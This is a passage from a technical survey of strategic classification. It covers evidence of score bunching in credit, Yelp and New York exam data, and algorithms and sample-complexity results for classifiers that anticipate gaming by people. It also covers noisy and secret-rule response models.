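Jagadeesan and colleagues compare the standard model's prediction with three sets of real scores, beginning with credit scores. American lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime-rate loans. If borrowers had played best responses to that cut-off, many would have scored exactly 620 and few just below it. But in a dataset from 2003, the scores appear to be spread smoothly across the full range from 300 to 850.

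The dataset of 301,536 credit scores comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), a paper about fairness in lending. The paper calls them FICO scores, after the best-known American credit score, but they are TransRisk scores, which the credit bureau TransUnion calculates with its own formula. Someone who had raised their FICO score to exactly 620 might have a TransRisk score some way above or below that, so a spike in the distribution of FICO scores could be only a gentle bump in the distribution of TransRisk scores.

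Another problem is that the sample comes from the Federal Reserve Board's 2007 *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring*, which replaced each score with the person's rank in the population, on a scale from 1 to 100. Scores that nobody has get no rank, so an empty band below 620 would disappear. A cluster just above 620 would also spread out, unless everyone in it had exactly the same score. If the smooth curves in the 2016 paper derive from these ranks, they are nearly useless as a test of the standard model. The sample is also nationally representative, so it includes many people who were not looking for a loan and had no reason to change their scores.

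*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) provides better evidence, from the mortgage market before the financial crisis. The distribution of FICO scores in the US population in 2004 was smooth through 620. But among more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors, those made with little documentation of the borrower's income or assets were about twice as common just above 620 as just below it.

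Keys and colleagues attribute this jump to lenders, who could more easily sell a loan to investors if the borrower's score was at least 620, although the loan data alone might seem to confirm the standard model's forecast. They report that borrowers find it hard to move a FICO score to a chosen value, and that any improvement takes about three to six months. They also used a natural experiment in New Jersey and Georgia, which passed and later repealed laws against predatory lending that made such loans harder to sell. The jump shrank while the laws were strictly enforced and came back soon after repeal, which suggests that it was caused by lenders rather than by borrowers slowly improving their scores. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) dispute the theory that the ease of selling loans produced the 620 rule, and the two sides also disagree about which loans the rule applied to.

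The population's scores do look smooth, but this is only limited evidence about whether borrowers best-respond. Lenders use different scores and cut-offs. The Federal Reserve Board describes several scores on the market, and *Credit Scores* (2024) mentions separate ones for vehicle loans and credit cards. Keys and colleagues found that the jump was at 600 for loans with full documentation. Even borrowers who calculated perfectly would therefore aim at different numbers, and each spike would be smaller. Jagadeesan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that lenders may use other features and other cut-offs. They claim that best responses to a single threshold on the credit score can't explain the data, and this seems right for the FICO distribution that Keys and colleagues show. However, we would also see a smooth curve if hardly anyone tried to change their score, so we can't tell from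 it whether borrowers respond imperfectly or not at all.

### Restaurant ratings on Yelp

The review site Yelp rounds a restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.74 appears as 3.5 stars and one of 3.75 as 4. According to *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, a study of the site, one extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9%, though chains do not benefit. This gives independent restaurants an incentive to raise their ratings, which they can do by posting fake reviews.

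Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, compared restaurants on either side of the points where average ratings round up to the next half star, and found that an extra half star made them sell out more often. This comparison is fair only if restaurants can't choose their side, so a pile-up just above the rounding points would have been a warning sign. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite the study because it found no significant jump in the number of restaurants there.

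This is closer to a proper test than the credit scores, because everyone faces the same public rule and the incentive is large. But restaurants do not fully control their ratings. If a restaurant has 50 reviews that average 3.7, two fake five-star reviews raise the average to exactly 3.75 and the displayed rating to 4 stars. One honest one-star review then lowers the average to 3.70 and the displayed rating to 3.5. Later reviews from real customers would therefore blur a spike even if every owner had calculated perfectly at the start. The lack of a significant jump also doesn't rule out a small one.

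Megan Hunter of Boston College, by contrast, finds excessive bunching of firms' ratings around rounding thresholds, so the Yelp result is not a safe basis for saying that ratings never bunch. Hunter infers, partly from changes in the services firms provide, that firms work to push their ratings past a threshold and then keep them there. If those changes make customers better off, some of the bunching is improvement and not gaming, and the forecasting procedure should not keep the old labels.

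### New York's exit exams

The clearest spike is in scores on the Regents exams, which New York State high school students take to graduate. Students needed 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a Regents Diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a lesser diploma. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined about 1.6 million exams that more than 500,000 New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. The scores form a smooth curve except around 55 and 65, where too few fall just below the cut-off and too many fall at or just above it.

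Dee and colleagues estimated how many exams would have received scores near the cut-offs if nobody had interfered, by fitting a smooth curve to the number of exams at each of the remaining scores. They then counted the exams missing below each cut-off and the extra ones at or above it. The two numbers were about equal, as one would expect if exams had moved from one side to the other. They estimated that about 44% of the scores close enough to a cut-off to be raised over it had been inflated, or about 6% of all core exams.

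Teachers manipulated the scores. They graded the exams of students at their own schools, and in mathematics and science the rules required them to grade any exam with a score from 60 to 64 a second time. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just short, and the manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 the state moved grading to central locations, where teachers from other schools graded the exams, and the manipulation disappeared.

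The graders were in nearly the position that the standard model gives to agents. They knew the cut-off, could see the student's answers, had the chart that converts points into a final score, and could choose how many points to award. Their response also resembles an approximate best response. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a grader who wanted to help a student with 63 had to give them 67. The excess in such subjects therefore extends a few points past the cut-off.

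But the band below the cut-off was thin but not empty, because graders left more than half of the scores near a cut-off unchanged. A forecast in which graders raised every such score would have predicted about twice as much inflation as occurred. Inflation also varied widely between schools, from 24% of marginal scores at the 10th percentile of schools to almost 60% at the 90th. Dee and colleagues found that student characteristics and official incentives such as school ratings explained little of this variation. They think many teachers inflated scores to spare students the consequences of failing. A decision-maker would have struggled to put a value on that benefit in advance.

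The students had at least as much at stake as their teachers, but they did not see the conversion chart, so they could hardly aim for exactly 65. The usual way to raise a score was to learn more. The cut-off was 65 both before and after 2012, and the distribution of scores around it was smooth once teachers no longer graded their own students' exams.

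## How to choose a classifier against the predicted response

A decision-maker who can forecast the shifted population for any classifier can also look for the classifier with the best forecast. Hardt and colleagues judge a classifier by its accuracy after agents have responded. They assume that a person's original features x settle the true label, which they write as h(x). A classifier f scores a point for each person whose new features Δ(x) lead to the decision that matches h(x). They call the highest share of correct decisions that any classifier can reach the strategic maximum:

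OPT = max over f of Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)].

The strategic maximum can be below 100% even for a decision-maker who knows everyone's true label. Suppose a lender's applicants face a linear cost of 0.5 per point of payment record and 1 per point of savings. One applicant has 10 points of payment record and 5 of savings, worth 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 10. Another has 4 and 8, worth 0.5 × 4 + 8 = 10. Because the totals are equal, each can show the other's features at zero cost, so every classifier ends up accepting both or rejecting both. If only one of them would repay, the lender will misclassify one of the two.

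A real lender has only a sample of past applicants with their labels. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues found a fast algorithm that takes such a sample and a description of the cost function and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a classifier whose accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum.

### Searching for a single cut-off

Under a separable cost, max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, an agent pays the price c₂(y) of the new features minus the value c₁(x) of the old ones. Take any classifier, however complicated, and let s be the lowest price among the features it accepts. A person who starts with features worth c₁(x) can get in by paying s − c₁(x), and will do so if this is less than 2, the benefit of acceptance in Hardt and colleagues' units. The classifier therefore ends up accepting exactly the people with

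c₁(x) > s − 2.

Only s affects who is accepted. A rule that accepts all features with a c₂ value of at least s admits the same people as the complicated classifier, so the decision-maker only needs to consider cut-offs on c₂.

With a linear cost function, the costs therefore determine the classifier's weights, and the repayment data determine only the cut-off. The lender should use 0.5 × payment record + 1 × savings. Even if payment record predicts repayment far better than savings does, the lender gains nothing by giving it more weight, because applicants would trade savings for a better payment record.

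The decision-maker sets the cut-off at t + 2 to accept the people whose features were originally worth more than t. Algorithm 1 in the paper finds the best t from the sample. It tries the value of each person's original features as t, plus the option of rejecting everyone, and counts the mistakes each choice would make after people respond. A sample of m people gives m + 1 candidates, so the search is quick.

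Suppose a school has records of six families, who had 15, 35, 60, 80, 95 and 140 books. The children from the homes with 60, 80 and 140 books did well. As before, a book costs £4 and a place is worth £300. A family will buy up to 74 books, since 75 would cost as much as the place is worth.

| Accept families who started with at least | Cut-off to announce | Mistakes out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 15 books | 89 | 3 |
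| 35 books | 109 | 2 |
| 60 books | 134 | 1 |
| 80 books | 154 | 2 |
| 95 books | 169 | 3 |
| 140 books | 214 | 2 |
| Accept nobody | None | 3 |

The school announces a threshold of 134 books. The family with 60 books buys 74 more for £296, while the family with 35 would need 99 more and buys none. If the school had announced 60, every family could have afforded to reach it, and the school would have made three mistakes.

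Six families are too few to trust. Hardt and colleagues prove that their guarantee holds once the sample size m satisfies

R_m(H) + 2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The middle term allows for the chance that a cut-off looks good on the sample by luck, and the last term grows if the decision-maker wants more certainty. R_m(H) is the Rademacher complexity of H, the set of possible true labelling rules. It measures how well the rules in H can match coin flips on m examples. It matters when a school wants to reuse the same records for many purposes, such as predicting academic success now and basketball talent later, and is zero for one fixed purpose. In that case, guaranteeing a result within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% probability takes about 400,000 examples. That is the worst case, and finding a sensible cut-off would usually take far fewer.

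Surprisingly, Algorithm 1 stays fast even when h is computationally hard to learn. For such an h, no known algorithm can recover the rule from examples in a reasonable time, even though the examples contain enough information. Algorithm 1 only counts mistakes at m + 1 cut-offs, which doesn't require recovering h. Hardt and colleagues explain that the agents' moves "smooth out" the difficulty. If two people's features have the same price, every classifier treats them alike, so knowing why their labels differ would not help.

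This guarantee can be weak, because the algorithm only has to come close to the strategic maximum. If true labels have little to do with prices, that maximum is barely higher than the accuracy of giving everyone the more common label.

### Several price lists, and costs in general

People can sometimes reach the same features in more than one way. A student might raise a test score by paying a tutor or by giving up a job to study, and each route has its own cost function. Hardt and colleagues model this as the minimum of k separable costs, so each agent uses the route that costs them least. The decision-maker then needs to consider only classifiers that set one cut-off for each route and require an applicant to meet them all. After agents respond, the classifier admits anyone who started no more than 2 below the cut-off for at least one route.

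Algorithm 2 tries every combination of cut-offs. With 1,000 examples and one price list there are 1,001 candidates, but with three lists there are about a billion. The number of examples required grows much more slowly, because k appears in the condition above only inside the square root of the middle term, which becomes 2√(k ln(m + 1)/m).

Any cost function on a finite set of possible features is the minimum of some number of separable costs, but that number may be as large as the square of the set's size. Fewer are enough for a close approximation if the cost is a distance and everybody is close to one of a few landmarks, since going through the nearest landmarks then costs nearly the same as going directly.

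Hardt and colleagues prove that finding a nearly best classifier is NP-hard for general cost functions, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast solution. This is true even if the decision-maker knows every true label and the cost is a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions and is never lower when the change goes through an intermediate point.

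The proof starts from a known hard problem, 3SAT. Its input is a list of m clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether we can set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. Hardt and colleagues turn the list into a population in which every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5. Acceptance is worth 2, so people make the cheaper moves and never the others. The population has four parts:

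- For each pair of clauses, there is a group of 2K qualified people, where K is a large number.
- For each of the three terms in each clause, there is a group of K(m − 1 − 1/m) unqualified people.
- For each pair of terms that come from different clauses and don't contradict each other, there is a "bridge" with almost nobody on it. The qualified group for those two clauses can reach the bridge cheaply, and so can the unqualified groups for the two terms.
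- One enormous unqualified group can cheaply reach the features of every qualified group.

Rejecting everyone is quite accurate, and the decision-maker can do better only by admitting qualified groups. Accepting those groups' own features would also let in the enormous group, so admitting the qualified groups requires accepting bridges. But each bridge also lets in two unqualified groups.

Ten clauses give 45 qualified groups, which contain 90K people in total. If the bridges use only ten terms, one from each clause, they let in 10 × 8.9K = 89K unqualified people, and the decision-maker gains K. If they use eleven terms, they let in 97.9K unqualified people, and the decision-maker loses. It also loses if it admits only the 36 pairs among nine clauses, because it then lets in 72K qualified people and 80.1K unqualified ones. The decision-maker therefore gains only if it can pick one term from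 each clause without contradiction, and such a choice solves the 3SAT problem.

Hardt and colleagues built this population to be difficult, and real applicants may not resemble it. The theorem also concerns a margin of error that shrinks as the population grows, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm that always comes within, say, one percentage point of the best classifier.

### A trial on spam reviews

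Hardt and colleagues tried Algorithm 1 on data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network where users recommend and review places. The dataset has 60 features for each of 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam. Hardt and colleagues used the 15 features that best separated spam from other reviews, and rescaled each to have a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues set the costs by hand to reflect the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a review. Removing a web address or phone number is costly, and so is gaining followers. Adding words or capital letters costs a tenth as much per unit. They describe the exact values as rather arbitrary.

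The researchers simulated all the gaming in this experiment by calculating the best response for each record and changing the record accordingly.

If the simulated spammers had faced exactly the costs that the algorithm assumed, it would have had an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore gave the two sides different costs. The simulated spammers paid

(1 − q) max{0, a · (z − x)} + q‖z − x‖²,

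where a is the list of hand-set costs and q is the share of a quadratic cost. The algorithm assumed a purely linear cost, with weights that the researchers had distorted at random. In one set of runs the distorted weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. The researchers also varied how far the spammers would go for acceptance.

Algorithm 1 was more accurate than a linear support vector machine (SVM), even with only a small amount of gaming and substantial errors in the assumed cost. A linear SVM is a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin and doesn't account for gaming.

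A hybrid method combines Algorithm 1 with the SVM. Algorithm 1's weights come from the assumed cost, so they don't reflect which features distinguish spam from other reviews, while the SVM's weights do. The hybrid mixes the SVM's weights into the assumed cost and then finds the cut-off as before. Depending on the mixture, it ranges from Algorithm 1 to the SVM with a stricter cut-off. The hybrid was more accurate than Algorithm 1 alone for a broad range of settings.

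Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, reran the experiment and got less encouraging results for Algorithm 1. An ordinarily trained classifier was 81% accurate without gaming and about 54% accurate with it, when giving every review the same label would score 50%. Algorithm 1 reached about 69% when the spammers' cost was almost linear, but dropped quickly to 50% as the cost's quadratic share rose. Levanon and Rosenfeld's own method reached about 80% once that share was at least 0.2.

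The difference may be partly due to the amount of gaming. Hardt and colleagues used a moderate amount when they tested distorted weights, while the spammers in the rerun would accept a cost up to the full benefit of 2. The rerun also favours the new method, because that method trained on the cost function that the simulated spammers used in the test. Still, the rerun shows that Algorithm 1 can do badly when the true cost is not separable.

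### Training on predicted responses

Ordinary distance costs are not separable, but they are easy to handle if the classifier is linear and everyone has the same costs. As Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld note, the best classifier is then the one that would be best without gaming, with a higher threshold. Gaming does not reduce accuracy in this case. In the previous section's worked example, the best threshold moved from 0.5 to 1.5 and the error stayed at 15.9%. A separable cost, by contrast, fixes the classifier's weights and may leave it with little accuracy.

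For other costs and classifiers there is usually no such shortcut. Levanon and Rosenfeld propose strategic empirical risk minimisation. The ordinary version, empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on the training examples, where the loss is a penalty for wrong or doubtful predictions. The strategic version first replaces each example's features with the predicted response:

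minimise over f: Σ loss(f, Δ_f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λR(f).

R(f) is an optional penalty for properties of the classifier that the decision-maker wants to avoid, and λ sets its strength. The classifier f appears twice in the loss because it determines how people move and then classifies them.

The standard way to train a model is to adjust its weights in small steps that each reduce the loss. This doesn't work directly with best responses, because of the sudden jumps that an earlier section described. Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore replace the classifier's accept-or-reject output, as the modelled agent sees it, with a smooth curve in the score u:

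σ(u) = ½√((u/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((u/τ − 1)² + 1).

The curve rises from −1 to 1, approaching a sudden jump as τ gets smaller. Finding the response is still difficult because the first square root curves the wrong way for a maximisation. The method replaces that square root with its tangent line at the current guess, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the new answer. The predicted response now varies smoothly with the weights, so the training software can compute how a change in the weights would move each person.

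For linear classifiers there is a simpler device, the strategic hinge loss, which Levanon and Rosenfeld introduced in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022). The ordinary hinge loss, which SVMs use, is max{0, 1 − y(w · x)}, where y is 1 or −1. If we apply it to features after gaming, everyone who moved has a score of exactly 0 and a loss of exactly 1, whether the decision about them was right or wrong. The strategic version uses the original features and credits everyone with the furthest they could have moved:

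max{0, 1 − y(w · x + 2‖w‖)}.

This formula, as given in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023), does not require computing a response. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) describes the strategic hinge as a common choice of loss for the standard problem.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested their method on data about credit cards, card fraud and firms in financial distress, again with simulated gaming. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary training is without gaming. For the firms, they used a recurrent neural network, which reads a firm's history year by year, and assumed that firms could change only their latest figures. The network trained to anticipate gaming was about 15 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored gaming.

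These results depend on knowing the right response model. In a test on artificial data, Levanon and Rosenfeld let people move only along a curve, so that changing one feature forced a change in another. A classifier trained on the assumption that people could move freely was 52% accurate, compared with 89% for one trained as if nobody would move. Accuracy rose to 98% when the method estimated the curve from the data and restricted the predicted moves to it.

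If the decision-maker knows only a range of possible costs, it can choose the classifier that does best under the least favourable cost in the range. In another artificial test, people's true cost was a quarter of what the decision-maker believed. A classifier trained on the mistaken cost was 74% accurate, one trained for the worst case was 91% accurate, and one trained on the true cost was nearly perfect.

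Neural networks that take the changeable features as inputs are harder to train in this way. In 2026, Geary and colleagues combined their method for finding responses, described earlier, with two ways of training. One alternates between computing people's responses and improving the network as if the resulting features were fixed. The other also accounts for how each change to the network would alter people's responses. They compared both with ordinary training and with an older method that alternates in the same way but finds responses with the score-based method.

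The method that accounts for changing responses had the highest accuracy under simulated gaming on six of nine datasets, and tied with ordinary training on a seventh. Its largest gain over ordinary training was on data about bank customers, from 80.8% to 85.5%. Most of the gains were between one and three percentage points, and only four were clearly larger than the margin of error. On one dataset, the simpler alternating method did much better, at 86% against 64%. The older method was less accurate than ordinary training on six of the nine datasets, including by 13 points on the bank data, so training on badly computed responses can do more harm than ignoring gaming.

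Training a classifier to be robust to people's responses also makes it less accurate if they don't respond. In their 2025 experiments on Give Me Some Credit, Geary and colleagues found that an ordinary neural network was 73.6% accurate on unchanged data, while one trained against predicted responses was 62.5% accurate. When everyone who could game the classifier did so, the ordinary network was 50.0% accurate and the robust one 54.3%. The robust network was therefore 11 points less accurate if nobody responded and about 4 points more accurate if everybody did. Unless the decision-maker was fairly sure that most people would respond, the ordinary network would be the better choice.

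### How many examples the search needs

All these methods look for the classifier that does best on a sample, which is safe only if the sample is large enough. For ordinary classification, the usual measure of what is enough is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a collection of classifiers can label in every possible way. A collection is learnable if its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it. Sundaram and colleagues apply the same measure to the decisions people receive after responding, and call it the strategic VC dimension. If it is d, a number of examples proportional to

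(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough to come within ε of the best classifier in the collection.

If the cost is separable and everyone wants to be accepted, the strategic VC dimension is at most 1. Every classifier then accepts the people above some value, so none can accept one person while rejecting another with a higher value. No two people can therefore receive all four combinations of decisions. This is why Algorithm 1 works without any assumption about the true labels. If the cost is separable but some people want to be rejected, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2.

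The VC dimension of linear classifiers on n features is n + 1 without gaming. Sundaram and colleagues prove that it remains n + 1 with gaming if everyone has the same distance cost, even if people value acceptance differently.

If each person has their own distance cost, however, the strategic VC dimension can be infinite with only two features. To prove this, Sundaram and colleagues place any number of people close together and surround them with a circle of points, one for each possible list of people to accept. They choose each person's costs so that moving to a point to be accepted is worthwhile exactly when the point's list includes that person. A straight line can cut off any one point on the circle, and a classifier that accepts only that side of the line accepts exactly the people on that point's list.

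Finding the best linear classifier may also take too long, even with enough data. Sundaram and colleagues study the favourable case in which some linear classifier would make no mistakes after people respond. If everyone has the same costs, and no qualified person wants acceptance more than any unqualified person does, a fast algorithm can find a classifier that makes no mistakes on the sample. The standard model meets the second condition because everyone in it values acceptance equally. If preferences can be arbitrary, or if costs differ from person to person, the problem becomes NP-hard.

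*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) considers people who each have at most k possible moves, such as opening a credit card or changing jobs. It proves that any learnable collection of classifiers remains learnable when people make these moves, and that a VC dimension of d rises to at most d log(kd). Gaming therefore multiplies the number of examples needed to learn by at most roughly log k, which is about 10 if people have 1,000 possible moves.

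They also show that this increase is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose three people each have their own eight possible moves, numbered from 0 to 7. We write each number as three binary digits, one for each person. Classifier j accepts only moves numbered j, and only from people whose digit in j is 1. No two classifiers accept any of the same features, so the ordinary VC dimension is 1. But after people respond, the decisions of classifier j on the three people spell out j in binary. The eight classifiers therefore produce all eight patterns of decisions, so the strategic VC dimension is 3, the base-2 logarithm of 8.

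Cohen and colleagues extend the result to a decision-maker who doesn't know which moves are possible but has a list of candidate answers. The number of extra examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the decision-maker has to see each person's original features and then use a classifier that accepts anything except those features. The person has to change something to be accepted, which reveals one of their possible moves. A bank probably wouldn't do this with real loans.

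Features such as income can take infinitely many values, so a bound that depends on k does not help with them. The counterexample by Filmus and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a learnable collection can become unlearnable in this case. They also give a stronger example, a single collection with a VC dimension of 1 that becomes unlearnable no matter how short the distance people can move.

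Gaming can also make learning easier. For example, the collection of all classifiers that reject only the people at some finite list of points is unlearnable without gaming, because it can produce any pattern of decisions on any number of people. If people can move even slightly, everyone on the list steps off it, and every classifier in the collection ends up accepting everybody. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that several collections go from an infinite VC dimension to zero in this way. They also prove that gaming never lowers the VC dimension of learnable collections that include every rescaled version of their classifiers, as polynomial rules and most neural networks do.

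Filmus and colleagues' positive result, for classifiers and moves that one can define with standard formulas, also limits the number of examples needed. If some classifier in the collection makes no mistakes, and the collection has p adjustable parameters, that number is at most proportional to

(p log(1/ε) + log(1/δ) + K)/ε,

where Filmus and colleagues prove that the constant K is finite but can't say how large it is. They do obtain explicit bounds for narrower cases, such as polynomial rules. Their theorems exclude moves that depend on endlessly oscillating functions such as a sine wave. They also concern only whether a person can reach an accepted point and not which one the person chooses, so they show how much data it takes to predict who gets in, but not what features those people will then show.

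## Response models for people who are misinformed, inattentive or biased

The methods in the previous section train a classifier on the assumption that everyone knows it and responds without error. Jagadeesan and colleagues use a more general framework based on the response types mentioned earlier. A type specifies the features a person would show for any original features x and any classifier θ. Once the decision-maker has a rule, possibly random, for assigning types to people, the same forecasting procedure yields a distribution map for any mixture of behaviours.

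The framework specifies what people do but not why. Jagadeesan and colleagues consider this an advantage because a decision-maker can observe people's responses, but their reasons are harder to infer.

### Why the frame needs limits

On its own, the response-type framework rules out almost nothing, because response types can produce any distribution map that keeps the share of qualified people fixed. The formal statement, Proposition 5 in the paper, also assumes that no single combination of feature values has positive probability in the base distribution.

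When each person has a single score, two response types, one for qualified people and one for unqualified people, can exactly reproduce any map from a classifier θ to the scores of each group. For each θ, a qualified person moves from their original score to the score with the same rank among those the map assigns to qualified people, and unqualified people move in the same way within their own group. This works even for an absurd map in which scores rise when a lender sets its cut-off at 600 and collapse when it sets it at 601. A lender could therefore find response types that fit all its past data perfectly and still learn nothing about a cut-off it has never used, so it has to restrict the types before it can forecast anything.

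Jagadeesan and colleagues propose two restrictions, one of which is that the cost of changing features from x to x′ can't exceed the value of acceptance, c(x, x′) ≤ γ. People can still be ignorant or careless under this limit, but their features stay within a certain distance of where they started.

The other, aggregate smoothness, concerns the population. The error of any classifier θ′ on the data produced by deploying θ should have a slope in θ′ that exists everywhere and varies continuously with both θ and θ′. The standard model does not meet this condition. In the earlier worked example, where moving costs 1 per point and acceptance is worth 1, a threshold of 0.5 puts 42% of people at exactly 0.5. On these data, a threshold of 0.501 would reject all of them, and the error would drop from 42.1% to about 15.9%.

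The only evidence for assuming smoothness is the credit scores and restaurant ratings discussed earlier. The assumption would have been wrong for New York's exam scores while teachers were still raising their own students' marks over the cut-off. Its main benefit is theoretical. It guarantees that some classifier is at least locally stable under retraining, which a later section covers, even if some people never react.

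### People who never react

Suppose that half the people in the example never change their score and the other half play best responses. The standard model recommends a threshold of 1.5 and forecasts an error of 15.9%. That forecast is right for the people who respond. For those who don't, the error at 1.5 is 42.1%, so the overall error is

½ × 42.1% + ½ × 15.9% = 29.0%.

With a threshold of 1.0, the classifier rejects half of the qualified people who don't react and accepts 2.3% of the unqualified ones, an error of 26.1%. Among the people who do react, it accepts everyone who started above −1. That includes half of the unqualified and excludes 2.3% of the qualified, so the error is again 26.1%. The overall error is therefore 26.1%, and no other threshold does better. The standard model picked the wrong threshold and underestimated its error by 13 percentage points.

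The loss from using a threshold of 1.5 depends heavily on how many people ignore the classifier. If 30% do, the best threshold is about 1.37 and the loss is less than half a percentage point. If 70% do, the best threshold is about 0.63 and the loss is 11 points.

In each case the standard model's threshold is too high, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a related general result. They consider a single score, with the chance of being qualified rising as the score rises, and all models that meet two conditions: nobody puts more effort into changing their score than acceptance is worth to them, and lowering the threshold never causes an accepted person to be rejected. Under mild further assumptions, no model in this family has a higher best threshold than the standard model. In the standard model everyone who can get in within that limit on effort does so, and the decision-maker therefore has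 to guard against the most gaming the limit allows.

### Noisy response

Besides people who do nothing, there are people who try and miss. In noisy response, the model that Jagadeesan and colleagues recommend, each agent best-responds to a classifier whose parameters are slightly off:

x′ = argmax_z [γ f_{θ+η}(z) − c(x, z)].

Here η is the agent's personal error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The model does not specify the source of this error. People may not have seen the rule, may not understand it, or may not fully control their features. Jagadeesan and colleagues keep the error even for a public classifier, partly because of a field experiment in Kenya that a later section describes.

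Suppose the announced threshold is 1.5 and σ = 0.2. A person who starts at 0.8 needs to move 0.7 to be accepted. If they believe the threshold is 1.6, they move 0.8 and are accepted with 0.1 to spare. If they believe it is 1.4, they move 0.6 and the classifier rejects them. If they believe it is 1.9, they decide the move isn't worthwhile and stay at 0.8. Someone who starts at 0.4 is too far from the true threshold for the move to be worthwhile. They will move only if they believe the threshold is below 1.4, and then the classifier always rejects them.

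Because people aim at different points, they don't bunch at a single score. The band below the threshold contains people who stopped short, people who wrongly thought they already qualified, and people who wrongly thought they had no chance. If the decision-maker announces a threshold of 0.5, about 25% of the population ends up between −0.5 and 0.5, where the standard model predicts nobody. The classifier accepts about 69% of people, compared with 92% under the standard model.

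The forecast also changes gradually, without jumps, when the decision-maker adjusts the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if two thresholds differ by d, the probability of any event differs by at most d/(2σ) between the two resulting populations. With σ = 0.2, changing the threshold by 0.01 alters any such probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the standard model, the same change moves the entire spike, which contains 42% of the population.

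A random shift in each person's final score would also have spread out the spike. But then someone who moved to the threshold at a cost of 0.95 might land 0.2 beyond it, for a total cost of 1.15 when acceptance is worth 1, and people who decided to stay would move anyway. When the error is in the target, a person who thinks acceptance costs more than it is worth stays, so no one's cost exceeds the value of acceptance.

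With σ = 0.2, the best threshold in the example is about 0.9, with an error of 23.6%, compared with 29.9% for the standard model's threshold of 1.5. In their simulations, Jagadeesan and colleagues likewise find that the best threshold falls as σ grows and as more people ignore the classifier.

The assumption that errors average zero implies that about half of the people for whom getting in is worth the effort aim too low and fail, however small σ is. As σ shrinks, scores bunch more tightly around the threshold, but half of the bunch stays just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe noisy response as approaching the standard model when σ shrinks, which is true of the scores but not of the decisions. It seems unlikely that so many people would stop just short of a published cut-off, such as 65 on an exam, because a student who is unsure of hitting 65 exactly would aim for 70.

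The table compares what the decision-maker should do under different assumptions about how people respond, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| What people do | Best threshold | Error at best threshold | Error at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All play best responses | 1.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All aim 0.2 too high | 1.3 | 15.9% | 17.8% |
| 30% never react | 1.37 | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Half never react | 1.0 | 26.1% | 29.0% |
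| Noisy response, σ = 0.2 | 0.9 | 23.6% | 29.9% |
| 70% never react | 0.63 | 23.3% | 34.3% |
| All aim 0.2 too low | 0.5 | 15.9% | 42.1% |

With an error of 0.2, the best threshold is 1.3 if people err upward, 0.9 if they err at random and 0.5 if they err downward. To set the rule, a decision-maker therefore needs to know which way people err, not only that they are imprecise.

### When the rule is secret

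Many lenders keep their rules secret, so applicants who try to meet them may fall short. Some people try to work out the rules from other people's results. In Germany, for example, a crowdsourcing project collected people's records to reverse-engineer the secret credit score of the company SCHUFA. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) model applicants who each see the features and decisions of m past applicants, fit a classifier to this sample, and best-respond to it as if it were the real one.

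The lender in this model is what Ghalme and colleagues call an optimistic firm. It uses a strategy-robust classifier, designed for applicants who know the rule, and hopes it will still work when they know the rule only roughly. The price of opacity is this classifier's error when it is secret minus its error when it is public.

In our example, a small mistake about the threshold can greatly increase the classifier's error. The threshold is 1.5, and suppose that everyone estimates it at 1.49. Only about 0.25% of people have an original score between the two numbers, so the estimate is excellent by the usual standards. But everyone who responds now stops at 1.49, and the classifier rejects them all. The error rises from 15.9% to 42.1%. If everyone instead estimates the threshold at 1.51, those who respond move 0.01 further than they need to, about 0.5% of the population no longer responds,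 and the error hardly changes.

Ghalme and colleagues call the people whose decision changes the enlargement set, since it can be far larger than the set of people on whom the true and estimated classifiers disagree. Under the public rule all of these people get in, and under the secret rule none do. Rejecting them corrects some of the public classifier's mistakes, but it cannot correct more mistakes than the public classifier made. If that classifier has error e and the enlargement set has share E, secrecy therefore corrects at most e and adds at least E − e, so

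price of opacity ≥ E − 2e.

Secrecy must reduce accuracy whenever E is more than twice e. In the example, E is 42.0% and 2e is 31.7%. When E is smaller, secrecy may reduce or increase accuracy, and Ghalme and colleagues give cases where it increases.

In a simulation where each applicant had a single score, hiding the rule lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 50 points when applicants saw only a few examples. The loss shrank to about 30 points when they saw 100 examples and then stopped shrinking, although their estimates were already close to the true rule at 30. A second test used 20,222 loan requests from the American peer-to-peer lending site Prosper, with the site's own risk scores as labels. When the simulated applicants knew the rule, the robust classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one is without gaming, which was 84%. When they saw only a few examples, it was about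 9 points less accurate, no better than if nobody had responded. With 4,096 examples each, it was still about 4 points less accurate.

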